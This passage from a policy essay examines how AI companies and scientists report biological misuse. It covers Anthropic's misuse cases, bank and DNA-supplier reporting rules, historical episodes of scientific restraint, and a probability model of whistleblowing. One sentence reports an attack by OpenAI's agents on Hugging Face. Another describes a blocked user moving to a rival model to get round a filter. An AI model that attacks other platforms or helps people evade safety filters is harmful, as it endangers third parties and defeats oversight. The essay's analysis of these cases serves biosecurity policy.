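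Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better. To judge whether research belonged to a weapons programme, he would want to see the scientist's publications, the institution's funding and links, and other signs that the country has such a programme. Readers can't look up any of this without names. Two former officials reviewed the report, but reviewing it is different from checking the conversations behind it. Anthropic could show the names and conversations to a few independent experts, who would publish only whether they agreed with its assessment of each case.

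Three months before the cases appeared, *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* argued that restrictions on biology should rest on data and careful study, not imagined catastrophes. The cases supply a little of that data. They suggest that scientists with state backing want American models badly enough to hide who they are, but they don't show that any of these scientists came closer to a weapon. The essay also argued that Chinese models would make any such restriction useless within a year. The chikungunya operator's switch to a competitor's model gives that claim some support.

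### Who has to act on a report?

Gounder notes that no American law required Anthropic to build the filter that blocked the chikungunya application or to publish the cases. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited the company for doing both. His more serious worry was that no federal policy requires anyone to assess the most advanced models, or biological models, for national security risks.

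The incident reports that California requires wouldn't fill the gap, because nobody was hurt and no model escaped control. In Europe, the Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to tell the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life. It is unclear whether this covers conversations with a chatbot, and writing a grant application is not obviously a crime.

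A company that finds its model being misused can report it to the FBI, but the FBI has no duty to tell the company what it did with the information, and it has little power over a laboratory abroad. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member country that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia and China have vetoes, but a company can't. If Anthropic knows something about a foreign laboratory that no government knows, nobody it can tell is obliged to reply.

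Some politicians have objected to relying on companies in this way. According to Common Dreams, Representative Greg Casar said the country was counting on AI corporations to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily. Five days after Anthropic published, ten House members from both parties wrote to their leaders that the public could not rely on "self-selected public reporting". MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* explains that the letter was about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had also chosen which biology cases to report. The day before the letter, President Trump had said the government already had enough power over AI companies.

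OpenAI published its own misuse report, about propaganda, on 8 October. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI didn't say how many accounts it had banned or who was ultimately behind them. But OpenAI rated the Russian operation on a scale researchers had developed to measure the impact of such campaigns, and it traced nearly 100 published articles to an Iranian operation. Biology has no comparable scale, so a reader of Anthropic's five cases has to guess whether the venom research was nearly as worrying as the bird flu research or hardly worrying at all.

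### How banks report customers

Banks have decades of experience reporting people who may be innocent. An American bank must file a suspicious activity report, normally within 30 days, if it has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves criminal money or has no apparent lawful purpose. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the Treasury, which stores it in a database that investigators can search. The bank must not tell the customer, and the law protects it from lawsuits over the report.

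American financial institutions sent the authorities about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year, or roughly 12,600 a day. A 2018 Bank Policy Institute survey of 19 banks found that law enforcement had followed up on only about 4% of their reports. The institute lobbies for large banks, which want to file fewer reports, and a report that gets no follow-up this year may help an investigation later. Still, no agency could give much individual attention to 12,600 reports a day.

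The economist Előd Takáts has described the problem as crying wolf. Regulators punish banks for missing a criminal but hardly ever for reporting an innocent customer. In 2024, for example, TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion over failures in its anti-money-laundering controls. Banks therefore report whenever they are in doubt, and investigators learn less from each report.

An AI company under the same rule would report many biologists. Suppose a million people use a model for biology and ten of them are working on weapons. A filter that catches nine of the ten and flags 1% of everyone else will raise about 10,000 alarms, of which roughly one in 1,100 is real. If a biologist then reviews every alarm and clears 99% of the innocent people but none of the nine, about 109 cases remain, and one in 12 is real. An office with two virologists could investigate 109 cases but not 10,000.

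### How DNA companies report orders

DNA suppliers do most of their screening before they report anybody. Under American guidance from 2023, they should check both the order and the customer. If the DNA matches part of a listed pathogen or toxin, or something about the customer seems wrong, the supplier should ask who the customer is and what the DNA is for. If the answers don't resolve its doubts, it should refuse the order and contact the FBI, whose field offices have coordinators for weapons of mass destruction.

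A specialist therefore reads few reports, each about a dangerous subject and a customer who couldn't explain it. Over-reporting is less of a problem than in banking, partly because a supplier loses a sale whenever it refuses an order. Under-reporting is probably a bigger problem, because the guidance is voluntary and a supplier can turn down an order without telling anyone. There seems to be no public count of how often suppliers contact the FBI.

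Under the banks' rule, a hidden location might have been enough to require a report, so Anthropic could have reported most of the 35 research efforts from its 30-day search. The DNA suppliers' rule would have required reports only on those that involved a dangerous subject and a user who couldn't satisfactorily explain the work. This second rule suits biology better, since most of the 35 were ordinary science.

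An AI company could question users the way a DNA supplier questions customers, but the process would need some changes. A supplier can hold a parcel while it asks questions, but a chatbot answers in seconds, so the AI company would have to pause the account or restrict it to harmless subjects in the meantime. A weapons developer could prepare a convincing story, but asking is still worthwhile because it gives the company something to check, such as whether the named laboratory has ever heard of the user. A legal duty to report unresolved cases would stop a company from closing an embarrassing account without telling anyone.

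### When the suspicion is wrong

In May 2004 Steven Kurtz, an art professor at the University at Buffalo, called an ambulance because his wife had died in her sleep. The police noticed the laboratory equipment and bacteria he used in his art, and federal agents investigated him for bioterrorism. His wife had died of heart failure and the bacteria were harmless, but prosecutors then charged him with fraud over how he had obtained $256 worth of them. A judge threw out the case in April 2008.

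Steven Hatfill, a former Army biodefence researcher, lost his job at Louisiana State University after the attorney general publicly called him a "person of interest" in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks. In 2008 the government settled his lawsuit for about $5.8 million and then cleared him.

Anthropic avoided this kind of harm by withholding names. Others almost immediately retold the cases in stronger terms than Anthropic had used, which showed why this was necessary. Gounder, for instance, wrote that the orthopoxvirus researcher wanted to alter the viruses to better evade immune defences. According to Anthropic, the application proposed to find the genes that disable an immune defence and confirm that removing one of them weakened the virus. If Anthropic had named the laboratory, its scientists would now be trying to correct Gounder's account online, and Weber's remark about weapons developers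 would appear next to their names.

They may also have reason to fear their own governments. Anthropic says that researchers inadvertently disclose secrets to its models, and gives the toxin case as an example. An official who recognised that project could accuse the scientist of giving state secrets to an American company.

A mistaken private notice can harm someone even if their name is never made public. If three companies and two governments received a scientist's name, she could lose her accounts and be refused a visa without learning why. Bank customers face a similar risk. HSBC delayed several payments for a British customer, Jayesh Shah, in 2006 and 2007 because it suspected money laundering. He sued, saying the delays had cost him more than $300 million, but in 2012 the High Court ruled for the bank because its suspicion had been genuine.

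Legal protection for honest reports is sensible, since few companies would report misuse without it. But when a report is mistaken, the protection shifts the harm from the company to the person it reported, who needs a way to respond.

Suppose Owen, the postdoctoral researcher, asks a hosted model to help him check what his own protein model predicts about dangerous viruses. Out of context, his questions look alarming. The company could restrict his account and ask him what he is working on before it told anyone else. A biologist at the company could then read his reply and perhaps call his university. If the company had good reason to think he was about to hurt someone, it would have to go straight to the police instead of questioning him.

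If the company did report him and then found that he was telling the truth, it would have to restore his account. It would also have to send a correction to everyone who had received his name, which it could do only if it had kept a list of them.

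## How have disclosure norms worked in other dual-use sciences?

While a company that reports a user is judging someone else's work, scientists have also had to decide whether to do experiments or publish results of their own that others might misuse. Five times since 1939, groups of physicists, biologists and mathematicians have tried to restrict such work or its publication by agreement, with little or no legal backing.

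### Fission, 1939–40

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible and feared from the start that it would lead to a bomb. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work and found scientific secrecy alien, and Szilard predicted that action would seem premature until it was too late.

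After the discovery of fission in December 1938, the urgent question was whether a splitting uranium atom releases enough neutrons to split others. Szilard wrote about this to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research, on 2 February 1939. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission released neutrons. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, describes a much vaguer letter that said mainly that Szilard might send a cable later. When six weeks passed without a cable, Joliot's team assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea of withholding results, and published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

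The real request, which reached Paris in a telegram of 31 March, was sensible. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share their results in manuscript. Enrico Fermi at Columbia University had first answered "Nuts!" but agreed to accept a majority vote. Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, as did a group in Washington that had also detected neutrons. Two prominent British physicists promised support. The editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important American physics paper, also joined.

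Joliot refused to withhold publication because he believed in open science and didn't expect everyone to keep a pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, he might lose the money he needed to develop nuclear power. He had also seen a press report that wrongly implied the Americans had already announced his team's discovery. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official history, attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*, but Weart's account is probably better because he worked from the telegrams and Joliot's own papers.

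On 22 April 1939, Frédéric Joliot's team in France published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. The estimate prompted scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps the Soviet Union, to approach their governments, and official research followed. The plan to withhold such results had been voluntary, so Joliot's refusal alone was enough to end it.

Secrecy returned with the war, as British, French and German scientists stopped publishing on fission after September 1939, but the Americans mostly carried on. When Szilard asked a government committee for help in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. That spring Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin arranged this by asking journal editors to send fission papers to a review committee before printing them. The review committee let harmless papers through and circulated the sensitive ones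 to a few scientists. Breit expected to publish the sensitive papers later with their original dates.

The editors agreed within weeks. Germany was overrunning France, which had changed many minds, and Breit needed the consent of only a few editors, whereas Szilard had needed every laboratory to agree. A committee could also catch dangers that authors missed. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published a result that pointed towards plutonium, because they hadn't seen its connection with fission. Smyth calls the system purely voluntary and very successful. It was still nominally running in June 1945, although by then most physicists were doing war work and had few papers to submit.

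Before Breit's committee existed, Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon could be used in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and gave up on carbon. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But the drop in published papers also revealed that research was being kept secret. TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little new research that wasn't secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had disappeared, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

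### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford postponed an experiment of his own after a colleague warned that it might endanger laboratory workers. In July 1974 he and ten others published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a letter in *Science* that asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, one involving genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance and the other DNA from animal viruses. They admitted that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and asked for an international meeting early the next year.

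Berg and his colleagues described the danger in a journal that any biologist could read. They asked people to postpone the work until they understood it better, but didn't ask anyone to hide a result.

Many scientists protested the pause, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes that Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had done the first cloning experiments, signed the letter although they were not on the committee planning the meeting.

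About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975 and replaced the pause with a rule that riskier experiments needed stronger containment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in July 1976. For some experiments, these required scientists to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. Congress and several states considered laws, but none passed. The NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money from anyone who ignored the guidelines.

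Fear of those laws also helped. One participant told Michigan Public (2025) that lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists others would step in if they weren't careful.

The danger from recombinant DNA turned out to be small. After 20 years of research, *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reported no documented harm to public health from millions of experiments, and most of the work no longer needed special permission. Pausing was still reasonable, because nobody knew in 1974 that the danger was small, and the pause delayed a limited set of experiments by about seven months.

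### Cryptography around 1980

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In the late 1970s it worried that university mathematicians would publish codes it couldn't break. An NSA employee, apparently acting on his own, warned an engineering association in 1977 that a planned conference might violate arms export law. The conference went ahead, and professors presented some students' papers so that their universities would defend them. The government also imposed a secrecy order on a device invented by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, then withdrew the order after protests.

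These clashes led to a study group of academics and the NSA's chief lawyer. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the system the group recommended. Authors would send papers to the NSA at the same time as to a journal, so the review needn't delay publication. The NSA would suggest changes and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to five people, three of them chosen by the president's science adviser, and could ignore the result. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that voluntary review would become compulsory.

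By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under a voluntary system for reviewing cryptography research. It objected to two, and everyone was satisfied with how those cases were resolved. But the count includes only authors who chose to take part, and the NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper would get past the system. The law review article *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* judged that the system had failed. In 1989, after the NSA objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle of Xerox, the company decided not to publish it. Somebody gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

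More secrecy would have had drawbacks. Wallerstein notes that American businesses needed strong codes to protect themselves from fraud and foreign sabotage. The codes that academics published in those years now protect online shopping and banking. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the 1982 National Academy of Sciences review that includes Wallerstein's account warned that relying on secrecy would eventually weaken American security.

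### The bird-flu papers, 2011–12

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison separately produced bird-flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The NIH had helped fund both projects.

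The American government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that could only advise. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the main findings without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The editors agreed to wait, provided the government found a way to give the details to scientists who needed them. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments.

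The government never found a workable way to share the details. In February a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The following month the board read revised versions, received a classified briefing and changed its mind, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Fouchier had clarified that his virus was less lethal than early reports suggested, because ferrets that caught it through the air had not died. Both papers were published in full by June.

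Redaction was difficult because Fouchier had described his main result at a conference months before the board saw the paper. The bigger problem was that no system existed for sharing the details with selected scientists. Those tracking bird flu in Asia had a strong claim to see them, but the only choices were to publish everything or to keep it from almost everyone. The DNA-screening researchers of 2025 avoided this problem by arranging managed access before their paper came out.

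The only legal constraint came from export rules meant to stop the spread of weapons. The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed a licence under these rules to send his paper abroad. He applied under protest and got one.

The pause lasted much longer than 60 days. The researchers ended it in January 2013, saying that work could resume in countries that had decided how to do it safely. American funding rules were still unfinished.

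### What American scientists have to report

The government published its first policy on dual-use research of concern in March 2012, while the board was reconsidering the papers. Pannu and colleagues quote the definition, which covers research that "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat" with broad consequences for public health and safety. The policy gave reporting duties mainly to federal agencies, not individual scientists. It told agencies to review the research they funded for work involving at least one of 15 pathogens and toxins and at least one of seven worrying effects, and to report what they found to the White House.

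A second policy changed that when it took effect in September 2015. A scientist working with one of the 15 agents had to tell a review panel at her institution. The institution then had 30 days after its review to tell the funding agency about any project that also involved one of the seven effects. If the work counted as dual-use research of concern, the institution had 90 days to send a plan for reducing the risk.

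Accidents at federal laboratories led the White House to stop new funding for some gain-of-function research on flu, SARS and MERS in October 2014. The halt ended in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them. Scientists had to describe the expected result in their applications, but the department sent only a few projects through the full review.

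The 2024 policy combined these systems and covered many more pathogens. Scientists had to assess their own proposals, watch for unexpected dangers during the work, and report anything covered by the policy to both their institution and their funder. Work that might make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic needed approval from a federal department before it began. The policy defined this most serious category by the effect of the research, whatever pathogen the scientist started with. Pannu and colleagues want tests of AI models to work the same way, because a list of known pathogens can't cover everything a model might do.

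In 2024 the White House recommended, but did not require, oversight of computer models that could help design new biological agents. Owen, whose protein model predicts the properties of dangerous viruses, could have shown his supervisor that guidance, but neither of them would have had to report the model.

The 2024 policy took effect on 6 May 2025, the day after President Trump signed an executive order to revise or replace it. The order paused federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy. The new policy must require federally funded institutions to report such research, including, as far as the law allows, research funded by others, and must make information about the research public. Violators can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The NIH told the scientists it funds to identify affected work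 by the end of June 2025, and suspended dozens of projects.

Officials missed the September 2025 deadline for the new policy and had still not published it at the end of the year. Unless a replacement has taken effect since, the 2024 policy and the pause both apply, each with its own definition of dangerous research. A scientist whose project fits only one definition may need to ask her funder what to report.

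The order could also help insiders. It directs agencies to make compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, so a technician who could prove that her university had lied about such research might be able to claim a reward under that law for exposing fraud. An insider who found that a university had released a dangerous AI model probably could not, because the order covers experiments with pathogens and toxins.

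### Mirror life, from 2024

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but life uses only one form of each. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making bacteria entirely from the opposite forms. Such bacteria might infect people, animals and plants that have no defence against them. The scientists asked that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that this would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. They thought making one was at least a decade away. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

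A technical report of about 300 pages accompanied the warning. In most of biology, a long public account of how something might cause a catastrophe would be a serious information hazard. Here the risk was smaller because nobody could yet make the organism. The warning also had to persuade scientists and funders in many countries, who would want to check the reasoning.

Scientists have since discussed the proposal at meetings in Paris, Manchester and Asilomar, but they still disagree about which research it should rule out. Cobb (2025) points out in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that mirror molecules may be useful as medicines, but some of the same research could also bring a mirror cell closer. The appeal has no legal force, and it hasn't yet faced a hard test, because scientists lose very little by giving up something that nobody can make.

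| Episode | Request | Who complied | What enforced it | What broke or ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939–40 | Delay printing and share results privately | American and British groups in 1939, but not Joliot; American journals from 1940 | Nothing in 1939; journal editors from 1940 | Joliot published in April 1939; the later review ran out of papers during the war |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Postpone two kinds of experiment | Apparently everyone | Colleagues' opinion and fear of new laws; NIH funding backed the later guidelines | Asilomar replaced the pause with safety rules |
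| Cryptography, around 1980 | Send papers to the NSA before publication | Authors of about 46 papers by 1982 | Nothing | Authors could bypass it, and the field outgrew it |
| Bird flu, 2011–13 | Leave out details; pause experiments | Both journals for a few months; leading flu laboratories for a year | Journals' consent and colleagues' opinion; a Dutch export licence for one paper | The board reversed its advice; the researchers ended the pause |
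| Mirror life, from 2024 | Don't create mirror bacteria | Some scientists who had worked towards it | Reputation, and funders if they agree | Still in place |

### Would the same conditions hold for biological AI?

Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. Wallerstein thought this made voluntary review unusually easy. The bird-flu dispute involved two papers and two journals. People in a small group can talk to one another and notice who has left the agreement, but Joliot's refusal showed that being few in number isn't enough.

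By this measure, restraint looks possible for the most advanced general-purpose models, which only a handful of companies can build. It looks much harder for biological models, of which Epoch AI has counted 1,196. Few groups can afford to train one as large as Evo 2, so an agreement limited to the largest models would involve far fewer people. But Pannu and colleagues note that retraining an open model takes much less computing power than building one from scratch, so each open release increases the number of people who would have to agree.

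Seeing the danger early also helps, but only if enough scientists see it. Szilard had worried about chain reactions for more than five years when he approached Fermi in 1939. Both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Companies and their critics disagree in much the same way about what to do when uplift trials find no clear effect.

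In biological AI, the best time for an early agreement has partly passed, because capable models are already public and nobody can recall them. But when Chan and colleagues reviewed the field in 2026, there was still no published case of AI designing a new virus that makes people ill. An agreement about models that could do this would come before the danger had been demonstrated, as the Berg letter did. The agreement's supporters would have to persuade people who doubt the danger is real, which Szilard couldn't do in time.

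The successful efforts also had an intermediary that scientists couldn't easily avoid. For Breit it was a small group of journal editors, and after Asilomar it was the NIH. The NSA could at least judge the papers it received, because it made and broke codes itself. Wallerstein warned that government agencies would find it much harder to assess papers in other fields.

Journals have less power over AI models, because developers can release a model without them. Arc Institute released Evo 2 with a preprint, before any journal had accepted the paper. When a journal does have influence, scientists may want it to push for more openness, as they did with AlphaFold 3. Public funders have more power, because most university laboratories depend on a few of them. A funder could require a safety review before a laboratory releases a model, but it could not require this of companies, which pay for their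 own research.

The biggest difference may be how much there is to lose by waiting. The pause before Asilomar delayed a few kinds of genetic engineering experiment by about seven months, when almost nobody was selling anything made with the technique. Anthropic has recently released a major model every seven weeks, so a seven-month pause would delay about four releases. Rivals could overtake a company that paused alone.

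Researchers give up less by waiting when the request is narrow. Berg and his colleagues didn't ask for a pause on most genetics research, and the mirror-life scientists left room for work on mirror molecules. An AI developer could similarly hold back a model's most dangerous biological abilities while selling the rest, which is roughly what the filters on hosted models try to do. An academic group that releases open weights can't separate the dangerous abilities from the rest so easily, and may have to delay the whole model.

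Szilard told the government's uranium committee that young physicists shouldn't have to give up publications without compensation, and suggested a special fund to add to the salaries of those who did. Breit offered credit instead, by having delayed papers carry their original date. A young researcher who withholds a dangerous biological model receives neither extra pay nor credit for the delayed work.

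### Did Asilomar succeed by avoiding the hard questions?

Critics say the scientists at Asilomar agreed because they discussed so little. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argue in *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the organisers reduced a large social question to the one risk biologists understood best, the escape of a dangerous organism from a laboratory. Biosecurity and ethics were not on the agenda, and the meeting barely touched on ecology. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy "in private". In an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, the historian Susan Wright writes that the organisers had to leave out military, industrial and medical uses because they wanted support for voluntary controls that the NIH had already decided to develop.

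The omission of weapons looks worst in hindsight. The organisers knew many participants were worried about biological warfare, but they thought the subject would cause alarm and said the Biological Weapons Convention already covered it, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). The Soviet Union was then starting the secret programme that Pasechnik later revealed. Cobb reports that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it.

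The meeting also left out money. A few weeks beforehand, Berg was horrified to discover that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly applied for a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out, the scientists' effort to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich.

Berg and Singer reply that they chose the narrow agenda deliberately because the meeting was short, genetic engineering of people and crops was still speculative, and the safety of laboratory workers and the public was urgent. They add that the public debate afterwards produced broad support for cautious rules, which officials could relax as evidence came in.

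Their reply is convincing about ethics and crops, which could wait a few years. It also explains why the meeting could reach a decision. Scientists could test whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory, but they could not settle by experiment who should profit from genetic engineering. The reply is much weaker on weapons, which were already real in 1975. Still, a longer agenda probably would not have exposed the Soviet programme, because its scientists would have lied. Critics may also be right about public trust, even if the rules worked. In a *Science* article that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted in part, Hurlbut argues that scientific self-regulation eventually led to distrust.

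The organisers of a 50th anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 took the opposite approach, inviting 300 people from six continents, including social scientists, activists and artists, and putting biological weapons and AI on the programme. Participants couldn't agree on a single statement, or even on one for each theme. Instead they published 27 appeals, each of which needed the support of only a tenth of those present. They hardly discussed gain-of-function research, although the organisers had raised it.

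Participants in an Asilomar-style conference on biological AI would also have to choose between reaching a decision and discussing every issue. They might agree more quickly if they left out patents, jobs and data ownership, but they would have to discuss weapons, because deliberate misuse is the main danger they would be meeting to address. They would have to guess what people would do with a model after its release, whereas the scientists of 1975 could settle the matter by asking whether a bacterium would survive outside a laboratory.

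## Which disclosure norms would reduce the risk of catastrophe most?

Legislators can't test a disclosure rule for biological AI the way scientists could test the weakened bacteria of the 1970s, and there is no public case of an insider exposing a hidden biological danger for them to learn from. They can still ask where a warning is most likely to get lost and which proposals would help there.

### A chain of four links

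A report prevents harm only if four things happen. Someone sees the danger, that person reports it, the report reaches a body that acts, and the action works. The chance of all four is:

P(harm prevented) = P(seen) × P(reported | seen) × P(acted on | reported) × P(works | acted on)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second term is the chance that somebody who has seen the danger will report it. Suppose the four chances are 0.8, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5. Then 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.06, so reports would prevent harm from six of every 100 dangerous models. These numbers are invented, and nobody has the data to replace them, but they show how much each link matters.

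If the reporting rate doubled from 0.3 to 0.6, reports would stop 12 dangerous models instead of six. Better testing could add much less, because the chance that somebody notices a danger is already 0.8. Even if somebody noticed every danger, the number of models stopped would rise by only a quarter, from six to 7.5.

That limit depends on how likely a developer already is to notice a dangerous ability. A chance of 0.8 might suit a company that hires people like Ines. A university laboratory that never tests its protein model for such abilities might have a chance of 0.2, which lowers the result to 0.015. Better testing could multiply that result by up to five.

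The links also affect one another. Many of the whistleblowers that Beri and Baker studied had doubted that anyone would act on a report, and people with the same doubt often say nothing. If a better regulator raised the third link from 0.5 to 0.8, the result would be 0.096. If insiders heard about the improvement and reporting rose from 0.3 to 0.4, the result would be 0.128, more than twice the original figure.

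Timing matters most for the last link. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the probability of this link falls towards zero because officials can't recall the copies. It stays slightly above zero because DNA suppliers and health agencies can still prepare. If it fell from 0.5 to 0.05, reports would stop fewer than one dangerous model in 100.

Suppose 60% of reports about open models arrive before release and the rest afterwards. The last link then averages 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32, and reports stop just under four models in 100. A rule that ensured every report arrived before release would bring the figure back to six, even if no more people spoke up.

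### Deterrence and leaks

The chain leaves out deterrence. Suppose 100 companies are each about to release a dangerous model, and ten of them fix the problem because they think an employee would otherwise go to the authorities. Reports then stop 6% of the remaining 90 releases, or about five. Deterrence could therefore prevent more harm than the reports themselves. Nobody has measured this effect, and doing so would be hard because a company that quietly changes its plans has no reason to announce why.

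The prospect of a report can also make a company test less or show the results to fewer people. If this halved the first link, reports would stop fewer than three of the 90, and the total would fall to about 13. That is still better than six, but a company that responded only by testing less would make everyone worse off.

The calculation also omits the harm from leaks. In the original example, people report 24 of the 100 dangerous models, and those reports prevent harm from six. If a leaked report did as much damage as the release of one dangerous model, the benefit would disappear once a quarter of the reports leaked. For models whose weights are already public, it would disappear once 2.5% leaked. That threshold is probably higher in reality, because an attacker who already has the model would learn less from a leak, but late reports still need more careful handling because they prevent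 so little harm.

A leak can expose a weak defence as well as a dangerous ability. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for DNA screening for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. One is "strategic ambiguity", which means that policies and disclosures should leave a would-be attacker unsure which suppliers might let an order through. A whistleblower at a DNA company with weak screening should therefore name the company to officials, but not in public until it has fixed the problem.

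### Who can receive a report now?

| Body | Who can send it a biological warning | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Mainly developers that have agreed to testing | Nothing |
| UK AI Security Institute | Mainly developers that let it test their models | Nothing |
| EU AI Office | Developers, and insiders through its anonymous tool | Documents, access to a model, safety measures, withdrawal from the EU market |
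| California's Office of Emergency Services | Developers and the public, about critical safety incidents | No clear power to make a company change its plans |
| California's attorney general | Employees, through a hotline | Penalties for broken laws, but no clear mandate over a lawful danger |

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has the best access of the American bodies. In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI had signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and its staff can test in classified settings. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*,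 reports that CAISI is also working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate models while keeping data confidential.

Assessing a report like Ruth's requires these skills and facilities. But CAISI tests models by agreement, and NIST describes the resulting improvements as voluntary. An employee covered by SB 53 could probably send CAISI a protected report, since the law allows reports to "a federal authority". However, LawAI points out that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The FBI can investigate someone who tries to make a weapon, but releasing a model that might help them is not in itself a crime.

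The British institute has similar strengths and the same weakness. Its remit includes the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, and it works with Ministry of Defence scientists, according to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*. It isn't a regulator and can't order a company to hand over a model or delay its release.

Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab won't fill the gap, because its stated tasks don't include receiving reports. *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, a government announcement reprinted by the St Kitts Nevis Observer, describes an independent non-profit that will begin by detecting outbreaks early and developing vaccines and treatments. The lab would also be an awkward place to report OpenAI or Anthropic, since the two companies have promised the lab up to £200 million in support, much of it as credit for using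 their models.

The EU AI Office can do much more. It is part of the European Commission, which under the AI Act can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover general-purpose models, so they don't apply to Owen's protein model, and withdrawing an open model wouldn't delete copies people had already downloaded. The office has the most power over Ruth's employer, but whistleblower law would protect her least if she reported there.

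### Six proposals

| Proposal | Link it mainly strengthens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A government recipient with biologists and secure handling | Acted on | Specialist staff, and less trust from the companies |
| Mandatory reporting before an open-weight release | Works, by arriving in time | Delays for developers of harmless models |
| Protection for contractors and academics | Reported | More false alarms and lawsuits |
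| Journal and funder conditions | Seen and reported | Paperwork for universities |
| A shared channel among developers | Works | More people who could leak a finding |
| Financial rewards | Reported | More weak tips to sort |

Having a competent recipient for reports would probably help most, because most of the other proposals assume one exists. LawAI wants California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services to have access to specialists and to work closely together. Ganz and Koch want every agency that takes such reports to keep the information and the reporter's identity confidential, and to meet deadlines. They cite the EU directive, which requires an acknowledgement within seven days and a substantive reply within three months. Three months is far too long for Ruth, whose employer plans to release its model in four weeks. A report about biological risk needs a first reading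 within days and an official who can delay the release until specialists finish their review.

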